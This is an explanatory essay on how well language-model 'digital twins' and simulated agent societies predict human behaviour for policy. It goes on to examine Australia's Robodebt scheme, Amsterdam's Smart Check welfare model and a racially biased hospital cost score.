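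The researchers then ran 19 new studies with 1,784 of these people and gave their twins the same questions. The studies covered 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a news article or apply for a certain job. Peng and colleagues registered the outcomes and the main measures of performance in advance, so they could not pick favourable ones afterwards.

To measure accuracy, they divided the average gap between the twin's answer and the person's by the range of the scale, then subtracted the result from one. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. They also measured how well the twins' answers to each question correlated with people's answers.

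| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The twins' accuracy of 0.748 was only 0.119 higher than that of random answers, and a model given no information about the person achieved 88% of that improvement. Adding hundreds of the person's answers to the demographic facts made no statistically significant difference to accuracy.

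Giving the twins full data about each person raised the correlation between their answers and the real ones. This can happen even when each twin's error stays the same, because the twins can better reflect how people differ from one another. Peng and colleagues give the example of two similar people who rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4. With only demographic facts, both twins might answer 3. With full data, they might answer 3 and 5. Each answer is still one point off, but the twins now correctly show which person feels less in control.

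Even so, a correlation of 0.20 is weak. If answers followed bell curves, the twins would put two randomly chosen people in the right order about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The twins' average answers were also off by 0.35 standard deviations. According to Peng and colleagues, a survey of about ten real people would typically come as close.

### What the distortions would do to a policy

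Peng and colleagues found five ways in which the twins distorted human behaviour. One was that the twins were too alike. Their answers varied less than people's for 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were closer to the answers of the model with no personal data than to those of the people they represented.

Simulated people who vary too little do the most damage when a policy depends on people far from the average. Suppose a council plans to charge £20 a year to collect garden waste. The most that residents would pay is £40 on average, with a standard deviation of £20, so about 16% would refuse. If the simulated residents have the same average but a standard deviation of only £10, about 2% of them refuse. The council would then get about seven times as many refusals as it expected.

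The twins were also too rational and knew too much. They answered factual questions about fees perfectly, and in a new experiment they did not show the *default effect*, people's tendency to stay with whatever option applies if they do nothing. A government testing automatic enrolment in pensions on such twins might conclude that it makes no difference and drop a policy that would have worked. In a well-known default experiment, however, the twins showed a strong effect, probably because of theory leakage from the model's training data.

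Another distortion was stereotyping. The twins' answers were closer to those of twins given only demographic facts than to the answers of the real people. If a transport department tested a bus subsidy on the twins, pensioners might all seem to want it and young drivers to oppose it. The department would then target the subsidy by age and overlook the pensioners who drive and the young people who can't afford to.

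Accuracy was also higher for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics, so a welfare office would get its least reliable predictions for many of the people it serves.

The last distortion was that the twins' answers showed more willingness to pay taxes for healthcare, more trust in other people, and more acceptance of algorithms in hiring than the people's answers did. An employment agency that asked twins about an automated hiring system would overestimate how many applicants would accept it.

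### Earlier tests looked better

An earlier study by Joon Sung Park and colleagues had much more favourable results. They built agents from two-hour interviews with more than 1,000 Americans. *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?* (2026) reports that agents built from both interviews and surveys matched people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire, 72.8% of the time. People matched their own earlier answers only 79.5% of the time when they retook the survey two weeks later.

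That comparison is useful because a twin shouldn't be expected to be more consistent than the person it simulates. Dividing one figure by the other gives 92%. But a high match rate may mostly reflect answers that nearly everybody gives, and Peng and colleagues add that they can't tell how much the interviews overlapped with the survey questions because the data aren't public.

Park and colleagues also reported much higher correlations, but they calculated them differently. They compared a person's answers with the agent's across many questions, whereas Peng and colleagues took one question at a time and compared answers across many people. Suppose Anna rates how much she likes holidays, housework and parking fines at 7, 4 and 2 out of 7, and Ben rates them at 5, 4 and 1. A simulation that predicts 6, 4 and 2 for everyone would correlate with Anna's answers at 0.99 and with Ben's at 0.96 across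 the three questions, even though its predictions don't show which of them likes holidays more.

Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, calculated both kinds of correlation for the same twins. Most of the correlations across people were below 0.30, while those across questions were medium to large. A shop could use the correlations across questions to learn which products are popular, but a controller needs the correlations across people to predict which people a policy would hurt.

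### Do better models make better twins?

Peng and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5, DeepSeek models, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Centaur, a model trained on psychology experiments. None did better overall than GPT-4.1, whose correlation rose to 0.23 when it was set to give less random answers.

Zhang and Ma tested newer models on 16 effects that the panel's human members had shown, mostly classic biases. Google's Gemma 4 reproduced five, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 Max six each. DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11, so the excess of rationality may not be permanent, but it was still severe in some models. About 45% of people typically refuse a vaccine in one imagined choice, but only 0.2% to 9.4% of the twins did in the five models for which Zhang and Ma give figures. A health ministry that relied on those twins would prepare for too few refusals.

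*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), which tests whether models can infer people's personalities from their writing, also finds that a low average error can hide a failure to tell people apart. Most of the models it tested predicted scores close to a typical person's. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, but only for some traits.

Some of the weakness comes from the data. Peng and colleagues trained a standard machine-learning method on the same 500 answers, plus up to 650 real people's responses to the question it had to predict. The correlation between its predictions and people's actual responses stayed below 0.29. So hundreds of survey answers contain limited information about what someone will do in a new situation, much as thousands of variables were little help to researchers in predicting how children's lives would turn out.

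In this comparison, the standard method needed real responses from about 180 people to match the twins' correlation, but only about 75 to match their accuracy. Twins are therefore of some use to a company that would otherwise have no data, but a company that can afford to survey a few hundred customers will usually do better that way.

### Simulated societies

A policymaker may care only about totals, and a model's errors about individuals could cancel out when added up. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) tested whether this happens in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does at least as well by refusing to cooperate, although everyone does better if all cooperate than if nobody does. Hundreds of people had previously played the game repeatedly with their neighbours in a network. The researchers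 put language models in the same network and compared the results for nine of them with the human results.

Of the nine models tested, Meta's Llama 4 came closest to matching people's behaviour. On a regular grid, its agents cooperated 29% of the time and people 37%, and in both cases cooperation fell early and then levelled off. Some of this agreement may be luck, because the researchers picked the model that matched best. Individual behaviour matched less well, with cooperation rates having a standard deviation of 17 percentage points among people and 7 among the agents.

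The agents' decision rules also differed from people's. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues measured how players' likelihood of cooperating depended on the share of their neighbours who had just cooperated. For players on the grid who had cooperated in the previous round, the agents' probabilities typically differed from people's by about 40 percentage points. Replacing a fifth of the agents with players who chose at random reduced this difference to about 26 points.

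A simulation can match the overall rate of a behaviour and still mispredict the effect of a policy. For example, two towns might each have 40% of residents recycling. In the first, 40% always recycle and the rest never do. In the second, each resident's chance of recycling is 20% plus half the share of neighbours who recycled last week, so the town's rate also settles at 40%. If a campaign then persuades a random tenth of residents in each town to recycle every week, recycling rises to 46% in the first town and to about 51% in the second, where neighbours copy one another. A council that had checked its simulation only against the original 40% could not know which result to expect.

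*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) compared twelve models with human results in five kinds of game. In one game, four players each get 20 points a round and decide how many to put in a shared pot. Every point in the pot gives each player 0.4 points, so each contribution benefits the group but leaves the contributor worse off. People typically give about half their points at first and about 15% by the end.

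Eight of the eleven language models with enough data started close to the human level of contributions, but none ended there. Seven contributed more in the last round than in the first, three did not change, and only one declined. An older model with a few lines of rules and no knowledge of language reproduced the human decline. Its players contribute according to what others have given, and their contributions fell from 48% to 7%.

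Fines produced an even more misleading result. When people can pay to punish those who give too little, contributions usually rise. With the language models, final contributions fell in four of the nine cases that Bin Tareaf could compare and did not rise reliably in the others. Contributions tended to fall most among the models that spent the most on punishment. A city that tested fines on these agents could have concluded that fines backfire.

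Small changes to the instructions also mattered. When Bin Tareaf listed the same two actions in the opposite order, cooperation by Alibaba's Qwen3-14B fell by 58 percentage points. Of 71 rewordings that added no information, eight had a clear effect and the rest did not. A controller could easily mistake such a shift for a response to the policy.

All twelve models were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, and several were from 2024 or earlier. They included versions of Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Mistral, Phi-3 and Qwen. The strongest models of late 2026 may do much better, though the twins' results give little reason to assume that a more capable model automatically behaves more like a person.

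### Correcting simulations with real data

Researchers can also correct a language model's output without changing the model. Fan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SYN-DIGITS*, use simulated twins to learn how the answers to different questions are related. Suppose Anna hates horror films but her twin loves them, so the twin's prediction of her rating for a new horror film is much too high. Across all the twins, though, those who like one horror film tend to like others. Fan and colleagues learn that pattern from the twins and apply it to Anna's own ratings. Because she rated earlier horror films low, the method predicts a low rating for the new one.

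The researchers tested this on 500 people's film ratings, with GPT-4.1-mini as the twins. The raw twins' predictions had a correlation of 0.35 with the real ratings. Adding people's other ratings to the instructions raised it to 0.41, and with the researchers' own method it reached 0.52. On the 500-question panel, the best correction improved every version of the twins, by between 11% and 417%. The largest improvement was in twins that the developers had trained further on survey answers, which started exceptionally low at 0.06 and rose to 0.30, the best corrected result of any version.

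Another study supports the idea that twins get relationships between measures right more often than they get individuals right. Lee (2026), in *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?*, gave three families of models people's answers to one personality questionnaire and had them fill in another. Lee then compared how strongly each pair of questionnaires was related among the simulated people and among the real ones. Across 139 pairs, the two sets of relationships correlated at 0.70 to 0.73. The models mostly got the direction of each relationship right but were less accurate about its strength.

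The correction works only if the relationships among the twins' answers also hold for people, and if many old questions are relevant to the new one. A film studio with thousands of ratings easily meets the second condition. A government considering its first basic income may have few relevant past questions. It would also be predicting what people say about the policy, which is not always what they do.

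To estimate population totals, Fan and colleagues weighted some twins more heavily so that the group's answers matched known survey results. This roughly halved the error in the predicted spread of answers to new questions. Stretching the twins' answers to fit the human spread is less useful for predicting individuals. When Zhang and Ma did that, the twins' answers became as varied as people's, but their correlations with individual people fell because the added variation did not match the real differences between people.

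Researchers have compared few simulations with records of what a population actually did. In *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins*, Koaik, Gupta and Sheikh (2026) simulated how residents of the United Arab Emirates changed their movements during the Covid-19 pandemic. They used ten invented residents, played by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, and tested the results against Google's data on visits to shops, parks, workplaces and other places. Fitting the output to the first year of data cut the average error in later predictions from 78 to 26 percentage points, compared with 32 for a standard statistical model.

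That average depends heavily on workplaces, where the statistical model's error was 70 and the simulation's was 8. The simulation was worse for grocery shops, public transport and time at home. Without workplaces, its average error would have been 29, compared with 25 for the statistical model. Koaik and colleagues suggest that language models help where people decide how to respond to a rule, and that statistical models do better where people follow routines. That is plausible, but ten invented residents and ten test dates are too few to establish it.

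Another approach infers how individuals behave from how crowds behave. In *Learning to Simulate Individuals from Macro Social Signals*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on prices in prediction markets, where people bet on future events. The model had to guess which groups of traders would react to a piece of news, and how, and then predict the new price. After this training it simulated individuals better, although it had not trained on any individual's answers. When Zhao and colleagues used its output to train another simulator, that simulator's accuracy on new people rose by 15.5 percentage points. The tests covered behaviour such as replies and ratings, so they do not show whether the model could predict the effect of a policy.

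The most direct check is to test the same policy on simulated and real people and compare the size of the effects. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) compares changes to simulated social media feeds with a field experiment on real users. A controller that has checked several policies this way has some reason to trust the simulation on a similar policy.

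### Can a simulated person be too detailed?

Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell (2026) argue in *Too human to model* that language-model agents can already be too detailed, whereas the remedy for a poor simulation has so far been more realism or more data. A model is useful because it leaves things out, which lets a researcher see what causes what. Agents that chat, remember and improvise bring back the complexity the researcher wanted to remove. Zeng and colleagues call the result an "uncanny valley", in which agents are more realistic than simple rules but still recognisably not human.

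It is unclear how a five-minute chat between two simulated neighbours should fit into a model of farming in which each step stands for a year. An agent must also be able to depart from its role to learn from events, but if it changes freely, it may stop representing the person it was meant to be. Researchers can add rules to control this, but they chose a language model for its natural conversation, and each rule makes the conversation less natural.

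This argument is strongest when the aim is to explain something. A transport planner who only wants to know how many people will take the bus could accept agents that nobody understands, if their forecasts had been right many times. The simulations of societies do not yet have such a record, so planners still need to understand why a simulation produces its results.

Bin Tareaf's work shows how hard it can be to find out why agents behave as they do. In one game, 24 agents met in pairs and had to settle on a shared name from a list of ten. With most of the models, the agents agreed so quickly that they seemed not to negotiate. Bin Tareaf then gave each agent the list in a different order. With seven of the eight models tested, the agents still always agreed, but they now negotiated and took roughly 1.5 to 2.5 times as long. The first explanation for their agreement was wrong, and Bin Tareaf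 discovered this only after reading the agents' transcripts and designing an extra experiment. With the rule-based players in the contribution game, by contrast, a researcher can find the reason for the decline by reading the rule.

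## Official inquiries into automated welfare decisions

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government used a simple formula to demand money back from people who had been on welfare, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. Many of them owed nothing. In 2022 a new government set up a public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, with the power to demand documents and question witnesses. The commission's report (Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, 2023) is more than 990 pages long, and the Tasmanian Times (2023) reprinted its overview.

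### A year's pay in 26 equal parts

People on Newstart, then the unemployment benefit, reported their earnings every fortnight to the welfare office, which reduced that fortnight's payment if they had earned more than a small amount. The tax office knew only what each employer had paid them over a longer period, often a whole tax year. For years the Department of Human Services had compared the two sets of records and had staff investigate the most suspicious mismatches.

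Under Robodebt, a computer compared the income people had reported with their employers' figures, and the department told people to explain any mismatch online. If they did not reply, could not disprove the employer's figure or agreed with it, the computer divided that figure equally among the fortnights in the period. The department then worked out what it should have paid them as if they had earned that average every fortnight.

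Suppose someone earned A$26,000 between July and December 2012, lost the job, and claimed Newstart from January to June 2013 while earning nothing. Spread over the 26 fortnights of the tax year, the pay comes to A$1,000 a fortnight, so the person seems to have hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefit. Under the income test of the time, the first A$62 a fortnight had no effect. Each dollar between A$62 and A$250 reduced the payment by 50 cents, and each dollar above A$250 reduced it by 60 cents. The reduction for A$1,000 is

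0.5 × (250 − 62) + 0.6 × (1,000 − 250) = A$544

A single person without children received at most about A$495, so someone who earned A$1,000 would have received nothing. All 13 payments therefore look like overpayments, and the calculated debt is 13 × A$495, or about A$6,400, although the person owes nothing. The department often added a 10% penalty, which would bring the debt to nearly A$7,100.

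The yearly total in this example is right, and for some purposes it would be all the government needed. Family Tax Benefit, another Australian payment, depends on a family's income over the whole year. Newstart depended on each fortnight's income because Parliament wanted to help people when they were short of money. By Parker's test of fitness for a purpose, the yearly total was adequate for Family Tax Benefit but useless for Newstart.

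### How steady were people's incomes?

The social policy researcher Peter Whiteford examined government records for the Commission and summarised the results on the tax policy blog Austaxpolicy. Among people with earnings, fewer than 3% of those on youth payments had a stable income over a tax year, compared with about 5% of those on Newstart and between 5% and 10% of those on parenting payments. More than 80% of the people with unstable incomes had periods when they earned at least A$200 a fortnight more or less than their average.

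Many people were also on benefits for only part of the year. Nearly 1.2 million received Newstart at some point in 2015–16, compared with about 783,000 at the start of that year. Governments had encouraged this pattern. Whiteford notes that Parliament had amended the law more than 20 times since 1980 to persuade people on benefits to take part-time and casual work.

So the department made both mistakes described at the start. It discarded the variation in people's pay as noise, although the law made each welfare payment depend on it. It then treated the gap between its averages and people's truthful reports as a sign of undeclared income.

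Whiteford's figures show that the assumption of steady pay was wrong for nearly everyone with earnings, but they do not show how many of the debts were false. Some people had been overpaid, and some of them owed at least as much, when the debt was properly calculated, as the department had collected.

The department also overestimated how much money there was to recover. Its staff had been reviewing about 20,000 mismatches a year, chosen as the largest and most likely to be overpayments. Robodebt's designers planned 866,857 reviews covering three past years and expected gross savings of A$1.1 billion. The Commission thought the earlier reviews had probably already found most of the money. Results from the most suspicious cases are a poor guide to how much money reviewing the rest will recover.

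### Counting silence as agreement

Robodebt relied on a second crude assumption, that people who did not owe the money would say so. The department's 2015 pilots had already shown that only about 40% of people made contact. Some of the rest had moved house since they were last on benefit. Others did not understand the letter, or thought their dealings with the welfare office were over. After taking advice on "behavioural insights", the department left its compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would have to reply online.

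People who replied could still end up with debts based on averages, because the website asked them to confirm their employer's total, which was often correct, without warning them that the department would then average it. People who disputed the average needed payslips from up to five years earlier, although the department had told them on its website to keep payslips for only six months. By late January 2017, 76% of the people who had been through the online system had debts based on averages.

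A department that counts silence as agreement will also get a false impression that its scheme is working. Suppose it writes to 1,000 people who reported their pay honestly but whose average pay suggests otherwise. If 600 never reply, it will record 600 debts and count them as correct.

Robodebt used a fixed rule, not machine learning. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* reports that the Commission called the system "extremely rigid" because nothing in it could change until someone rewrote the rules. Machine learning could have made better guesses than an equal split of the yearly total, for example by using the dates on which people had claimed benefits. But a yearly total does not contain the fortnightly figures, so even an excellent model could only have estimated them. A model trained on the department's records of past debts would also have learned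 to pick out people who do not answer letters.

Automation also let the department make the same mistake much faster. It went from about 20,000 reviews a year to 20,000 letters a week.

### What officials knew

In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that the law required actual fortnightly income and that averaging might not comply with it. In February 2015 Scott Morrison, the minister for social services and later prime minister, signed a memo noting that the law would need to change. The proposal that went to Cabinet soon afterwards did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way the department assessed income would stay the same.

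The department began sending letters at full scale in September 2016. By January 2017 the press had run many stories about people with plainly false debts, some of whom had first learned of the debts from debt collectors. One story was about a young man's suicide. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community organisations, had already written to the minister for human services to explain why using averages produced wrong results. According to the Commission, the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at that point. Instead, ministers defended it in the media for nearly three more years.

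During that time the government received several more warnings. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, investigated the scheme in 2017. According to the law journal LSJ, officials from both departments misled the investigation. Ministers then used the Ombudsman's mild findings to defend the scheme. A law firm advised in a 2018 draft that averaging was not permissible, but the department never asked for a final version. When a woman challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated it as zero rather than let the court rule on averaging. The government stopped raising debts based only on averages in November 2019, after its most senior legal adviser told it that averages alone could not prove a debt.

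According to Beach (2026) in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the government claimed at least A$1.763 billion in unlawful debts from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. In 2020 it promised to refund that money and cancel the remaining debts.

A first settlement, in 2021, added about A$112 million in compensation. The Commission then published documents suggesting that some officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared whether it was, and victims reopened the case. In June 2026, Justice Beach of the Federal Court approved a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million, of which A$475 million is compensation. Most claimants can choose between a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750 and an individual assessment. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the fixed payments should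 arrive between October 2026 and March 2027, and the first individually assessed ones in mid-2028. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them, if a false debt contributed to the death. Beach writes that there are many documented deaths connected to these debts.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* covers six people whom the Royal Commission had referred for investigation. It found serious corrupt conduct by two and no corrupt conduct by the other four. Australian member of parliament Kate Chaney's statement *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026) describes what the two did. A manager at Human Services deliberately misled Social Services officials while they were preparing the 2015 Cabinet proposal, and a deputy secretary at Social Services deliberately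 misled the Ombudsman in 2017.

The two inquiries differ in emphasis on Morrison. The Royal Commission found that he had allowed Cabinet to be misled by not asking why the legal warning had disappeared. The anti-corruption body cleared him of corruption and blamed the departments for his failure to notice that their advice was misleading, according to SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*.

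### A careful attempt in Amsterdam

Amsterdam's officials had seen other welfare systems go wrong and tried to do better. From 2019 they developed Smart Check, a machine-learning model to flag new welfare applications worth investigating. They hoped to investigate fewer people and find more real errors. Reporters obtained the model and its documents, and reported their findings in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) and a technical companion, Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

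The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets, earlier benefits and number of recorded addresses, and left out gender, nationality, age and postcode. The model was an *explainable boosting machine*, which learns a separate score for each fact (and sometimes for pairs of facts) and adds the scores up, so staff could see why it had flagged someone. It flagged applications that scored above 0.56.

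The city first ran the model on applications from 2021 and 2022, and experts checked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one. The model did not use nationality, but some of the facts it used were related to nationality. Caseworkers had the opposite bias and wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often.

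Lighthouse Reports' figures for the original model show how much depends on the definition of bias:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

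The model was biased against non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures and against Dutch applicants by the last, because flags on Dutch applicants were more often mistaken. The city chose the second measure because it wanted each group to bear an equal share of needless investigations.

If applications from one group deserve investigation more often than those from another, a model that makes mistakes cannot treat the groups equally by every measure of bias. Lighthouse Reports argues that reducing bias by one measure will always increase it by another, but a more accurate model could reduce it by several measures at once.

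To correct the bias, the team changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had deserved investigation, they gave less weight to people with non-Western nationalities and more to people with Western ones. They did the reverse for cases that had not deserved it. The gap in wrongful flags by nationality almost disappeared, but the gap between full-time parents and other people grew. The city's tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. Before the pilot, *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Algorithm Register, a public list of government algorithms, stated that the model was fairer and more effective than the city's staff.

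### Why the pilot failed

In mid-2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model. Investigations went up instead of down, and the share that found a problem hardly changed. The bias had also reversed, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. The city ended the pilot that November, after spending roughly €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 on consultants.

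The extra investigations arose because more than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Suppose a model correctly flags half of the applications that deserve investigation and wrongly flags 26% of the rest, roughly as the original model did for Dutch applicants. If 500 of 1,000 applications deserve investigation, it flags 250 correctly and 130 wrongly, so about a third of its flags are mistakes. If only 70 do, it flags 35 correctly and about 240 wrongly, so 87% of its flags are mistakes. The city could have reduced the number of flags by raising the threshold above 0.56, as Lighthouse Reports points out.

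The reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. Suppose the pilot had 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women. Even if the model treated both alike, chance would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in six. Chance may therefore have misled the city when it judged that the corrected model was biased, or earlier, when it judged that the correction had worked. De Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted another 12 months of testing, which might have settled the question.

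The labels were a deeper problem. The city admitted that staff had to use their own judgement about what deserved investigation. It had results only for people someone had chosen to investigate, much as the police in the urn model had records only from where they patrolled. A model with more parameters would have learned from the same selective and partly subjective records.

Bias also remained after the city stopped the pilot, because the city went back to caseworkers, who by its own analysis were biased against women and Dutch people. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called this "a bit like no decision".

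### Was the model to blame?

A rival explanation of Robodebt is that the formula mattered much less than the law, the pressure to save money and the burden of proof. Joel Townsend, who runs Monash University's law clinics, told LSJ that the scheme made disadvantaged people prove they owed nothing, which many could not do. The Commission also gives more attention to illegality, haste and dishonesty than to the formula.

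One way to test this explanation is to imagine changing one part of the scheme at a time. If the department had used the averages only to decide whose file to check, a false average would have wasted some staff time and perhaps led to a phone call to the claimant. The department did something close to this before 2015, when staff examined the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. If it had instead kept Robodebt's procedure but used a model that was right for 90% of the people affected, more than 40,000 people would still have received false demands and had to disprove them. The scheme would also still have been unlawful, because an estimate of someone's fortnightly pay is not evidence of what they earned.

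But reversing the burden of proof would have done much less harm if the figures had been right. Someone who ignored a letter that correctly stated their pay would not have ended up with a false debt. The crude formula and the reversed burden of proof were both needed to produce false debts on this scale. The burden of proof was easier to fix, because the department only had to return to its old procedure.

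The formula explains even less about why the scheme lasted so long. By early 2017 officials had good reason to know that the averages were wrong, so they would have learned little from a better model of claimants. Australia also had the free press, courts and civil society whose absence Scott counts among the conditions for disaster. These institutions stopped the scheme, but only after it had run for four years.

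The Dutch childcare benefits scandal also shows how a harsh procedure can worsen the effects of a bad model. Tax officials used a risk model to help choose which parents to check for fraud, and it treated a lack of Dutch nationality as a warning sign. According to the Pulitzer Center's report, the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents over six years, most of them migrants or migrants' children, and the scandal brought down the government in 2021. The model helps to explain who came under suspicion, but the consequences were so severe because parents who could not document a small part of their childcare costs could have to repay the whole benefit. Under that rule, a fairer model would still have led to the ruin of families, though a different mix of them.

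Amsterdam's model made many mistakes too, but a flag led only to an investigation and could not create a debt by itself. People under investigation could still have to hand over bank statements, receive a home visit or wait longer for money. The Participation Council, a committee that included people on benefits, objected that this was out of proportion when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city stopped using the model after a few months.

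### Appeals and human checks

People with a Robodebt could appeal to a tribunal, and several of its members cancelled debts because an average cannot show what someone earned in a particular fortnight. One member ruled in March 2017 that the method was unlawful. The department corrected the debts of the people who had won and went on averaging everyone else's pay. It treated these defeats as noise, as if each were an isolated error, when they all had the same cause. It could have appealed to a higher level of the tribunal, but that might have produced a ruling it could not ignore.

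The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so the public could not see the pattern. Many people never appealed, because the debt notices did not explain how the department had calculated the debt. The Commission recommended publishing important first-level decisions, opening the rules of automated systems to independent experts, and considering a body with the power to audit those systems. In March 2026 Chaney was still calling for stronger regulation of automated decisions.

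Human checks help only if the person checking can look at different evidence or reach a different answer. In the manual version of Robodebt that the department ran in 2015, staff still relied on the employer's figure to raise a debt when someone did not reply. In Amsterdam, one employee checked whether a flagged application was worth investigating, a second investigated it, and a third made the decision. Staff were trained not to trust the model too much. The city could also use their judgements to count the model's mistakes, although any prejudices they shared would have distorted the count.

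Robodebt's designers removed such checks because they cost money, and the expected savings depended on keeping staff out of the process. When the online system failed, the department had to bring in many temporary workers to handle enquiries, and it never achieved the savings it had promised.

### Which failures get an inquiry

A royal commission can uncover facts that testing a formula would not. The Royal Commission obtained more than 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses. A summary of its report explains that it quotes emails and briefings at length because there was so little direct evidence of what had happened. Those documents helped trace how the legal warning in the memo came to be missing from the Cabinet proposal. Findings about what individuals knew are less certain than findings about the arithmetic, since witnesses may forget or lie, and documents rarely record why someone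 failed to ask a question.

Governments set up these inquiries only after a scheme has failed publicly, so the Commission's report, like Scott's case histories, cannot show how often simple rules fail. Inquiries also miss schemes whose victims never find out that they were harmed.

Journalists can reach some systems earlier, but they depend on what officials will release. Amsterdam, which then believed it had built a fair model, gave Lighthouse Reports its documents immediately. In other investigations, Lighthouse Reports had spent more than a year fighting for similar records. Rotterdam told the journalists it had never tested whether its welfare model singled out vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency said it had never checked its own model for bias.

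## Audits of health scores, social media feeds and chatbot feedback

An audit can come earlier than an official inquiry, but auditors need data on both the proxy and what it stands for, and outsiders rarely get both for a commercial system. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) had both for *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, their audit of a score that American hospitals and insurers used to find patients who needed extra help. By industry estimates, scores of this type covered about 200 million people a year.

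### Medical bills in place of illness

Hospitals used the score to choose patients for programmes in which a team of nurses coordinates care for people with complicated illnesses. At the hospital in the study, patients in the top 3% qualified automatically, and doctors considered others in the top 45%. The software used the previous year's insurance claims to predict what each patient's care would cost. It did not use data on race.

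Black and white patients with the same score went on to have almost the same costs. In the top 5% of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But at the cut-off for automatic entry, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

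The bias arose because Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of illnesses. Even a perfect forecast of costs would have had the same bias. The crude part of the model was the assumption that equally sick people get equally expensive care. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several causes for the difference in costs, including poverty, distrust of doctors and discrimination by them.

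The researchers trained three new models on the same kind of data to see how much the target mattered, and looked at the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

| What the model predicted | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic illnesses in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Costs of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
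| Number of active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target nearly doubled the share of Black patients, to 26.7%, but made the model modestly less accurate at predicting costs. The study's most quoted result, a rise from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation. The researchers replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. The simulation used records of illness that a hospital would not have in advance, so 26.7% is a better guide to what a new model could achieve.

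Doctors corrected little of the bias, although they could see patients' records. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9%.

The score's maker repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. By its count, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the company made the score predict a mixture of cost and health instead of cost alone, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. They planned to include this change in a later version.

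### Better targets for the health score

A count of illnesses is also biased, because people who seldom see a doctor get fewer diagnoses as well as smaller bills. The count therefore probably still understates illness among people with poor access to care. It also gives mild and severe conditions the same weight. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that there is no single precise way to measure health.

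Hospitals can at least compare possible targets before they adopt one. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care Datasets* (2025) presents a statistical measure for this. The measure showed a clear difference between high-risk Black and white patients when the target was cost, but no significant difference when it was chronic illness. Among low-risk patients, racial differences remained whatever the target. *AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity* (2026) argues that checking costs against clinical records would have revealed the original problem in advance. That check could not have shown who would enrol, because enrolment also depends on trust, language and whether the nurses can reach people.

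Even a perfect measure of illness may pick the wrong patients, because the people at highest risk do not always gain the most from help, as in the tutoring example. Sheth, Anders and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization*, give the example of a patient in a coma, whose care will cost a great deal but who can gain little from help with appointments.

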